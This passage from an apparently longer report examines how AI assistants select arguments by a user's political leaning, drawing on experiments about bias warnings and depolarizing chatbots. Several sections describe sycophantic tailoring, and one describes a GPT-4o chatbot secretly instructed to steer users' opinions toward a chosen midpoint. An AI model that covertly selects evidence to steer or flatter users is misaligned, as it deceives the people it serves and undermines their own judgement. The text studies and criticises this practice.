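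Rewriting a user's question to remove their opinion can also remove relevant facts. Suppose a nurse writes, "I drive home from night shifts, so the charge is obviously unfair." If the assistant turns this into "Is the charge fair?", it loses the fact that makes night-time exemptions relevant. "How fair is the charge to people who drive home from night shifts?" keeps her circumstances and removes her opinion. The rewriting model has to distinguish circumstances from opinions, which is difficult when a fact strongly implies a view.

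A developer could tell an assistant to give the strongest case against whatever the user thinks. The disagreeable chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment made people's attitudes less extreme, but participants considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased. The developer could instead have the assistant give every user the best case for each main position. This avoids choosing arguments by the user's leaning, and it also works when the assistant has no information about the user's views.

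### Warning users

Searching again does not seem to help people who began with a narrow search. Leung and Urminsky had half of 130 participants search a second time, but their final beliefs were no less closely tied to their original ones. Asking people to think about missing evidence works better. In another study of 431 people, those who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive about caffeine than those who searched for its risks. The difference was 0.87 points among people who first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs.

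That prompt removed 48% of the effect, and similar reminders helped in experiments by Enke and by Brenner and colleagues. None of these reminders included criticism of the source, and a warning that the source is biased can have a very different effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested such warnings between December 2025 and January 2026. Each of their 2,144 participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants read one of three messages or none, then discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view and to stay truthful.

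| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI systems can be biased | Not distinguishable from no message | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party's views | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

The general message, which resembles the disclaimers that chatbots often carry, made no detectable difference. The strongest warning reduced the proportion of people who entirely abandoned their belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who received it wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

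The warnings therefore weakened the effect of evidence that was probably sound. People who had read the strongest warning also trusted AI slightly less in general and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. If people discount only the arguments they dislike, a warning could make a fair assistant polarizing. For example, under the adding rule, a supporter of the driving charge who gets two new reasons for it and three against moves one point towards the middle. If a warning makes her discount the opposing reasons by 28%, she moves only 0.16 points.

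The strongest warning was itself an example of user-dependent selection. Republicans read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and recently criticized their party. All of these claims were true. Afterwards, both groups were more likely than people who had received no warning to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

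A warning about selection would instead have to tell users that the assistant tends to favour their side. This would direct their suspicion towards the supporting arguments, and Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that users who know about sycophancy do better than those who don't. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only warnings of bias against the user's party, so their results don't show how real people would react to a warning of bias in their favour. Such a warning could also mislead people if the assistant had little or no selection gap, because they would discount good reasons for their own view. Developers should therefore base any warning on measurements of the particular assistant.

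### Chatbots that aim for the middle

A developer could keep selection and use it to bring people together. Walter, an economist at the ZEW research centre in Germany, instructed GPT-4o to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In his first experiment, the midpoint meant keeping American support for Ukraine at its current level. He gave the chatbot each participant's initial opinion and two sets of fact-checked arguments, one for moving conservatives to the centre and one for moving liberals. Participants could not see these instructions.

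The distance between the average opinions of liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, although most people did not change their answer. The distance did not change in a comparison group, whose chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their stance. That is some evidence that validation alone does little to increase divergence, but the validating chatbot also had instructions to avoid changing anyone's opinion. People enjoyed and trusted the depolarizing chatbot less than the validating one.

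This is selective presentation under the definition used here, because the user's leaning determined which arguments the chatbot had reason to raise, and the user did not know this. The chatbot's selection gap was presumably negative, since it had reason to tell supporters of aid mostly about the drawbacks and opponents mostly about the benefits. The method is not honest even if it brings the two sides closer together.

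The midpoint is also a questionable target. Walter chose it because people agree that depolarization is worthwhile but not on which position is right, and because the centre of a scale is a natural reference point. It was also the most popular answer before he screened out the people who had chosen it. But if the government doubled its aid to Ukraine, the midpoint, "keep the current level", would mean twice as much aid, and the chatbot would start persuading people to support a different policy. On a factual question, the midpoint may be wrong.

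Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests that hidden tailoring may be unnecessary. Participants talked to a depolarizing chatbot, talked to a person with a financial incentive to moderate their views, or read a fixed list of arguments for both sides. Opinions moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, and most among those who read the list, though the differences between groups were not significant. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who began at the midpoint, so some of the movement may have been chance fluctuation. Still, it gave no sign that choosing arguments for each person worked better than showing everyone both sides.

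### Choice, length and paternalism

Ibrahim and colleagues found that some people prefer an assistant that takes their side. If assistants present equal evidence by default, anyone can still knowingly ask for a one-sided case. A standing instruction is more of a problem, because someone who told an assistant to "argue from a conservative perspective" may have forgotten doing so when they ask about the driving charge a year later. The assistant could briefly remind them that the setting is on.

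People may also want broader search results more than their habits suggest. In a survey of 101 people by Leung and Urminsky, 84% expressed interest in a hypothetical "Search Broadly" button, though fewer might use a real one.

Balanced answers don't have to be longer than one-sided ones. Leung and Urminsky gave their narrow and broad chatbots the same limit of about 250 words, which leaves room for several arguments on each side. Even a much shorter answer can follow the equal-evidence rule, as long as every user gets the same few arguments.

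The objection from paternalism is harder to answer. A user who asks for reasons to support the charge may not want a lecture on its drawbacks, and a developer who insists on one is deciding what she should consider. The October Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. But an assistant that silently leaves out the drawbacks because she seems to support the charge also decides for her, and she is less likely to notice. Adding an argument she can skip interferes with her judgement less than withholding one she doesn't know exists. The depolarizing chatbots are more paternalistic than either, because Walter chose where people's opinions should end up and did not tell them.

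Even when an assistant presents equal evidence for each side, in most cases its developer still decides which arguments are relevant and which questions are settled. OpenAI has begun to consult the public about its rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules, though the company accepts that these studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives. Developers could also publish the arguments they use to test their models, so that people on each side could point out what is missing.
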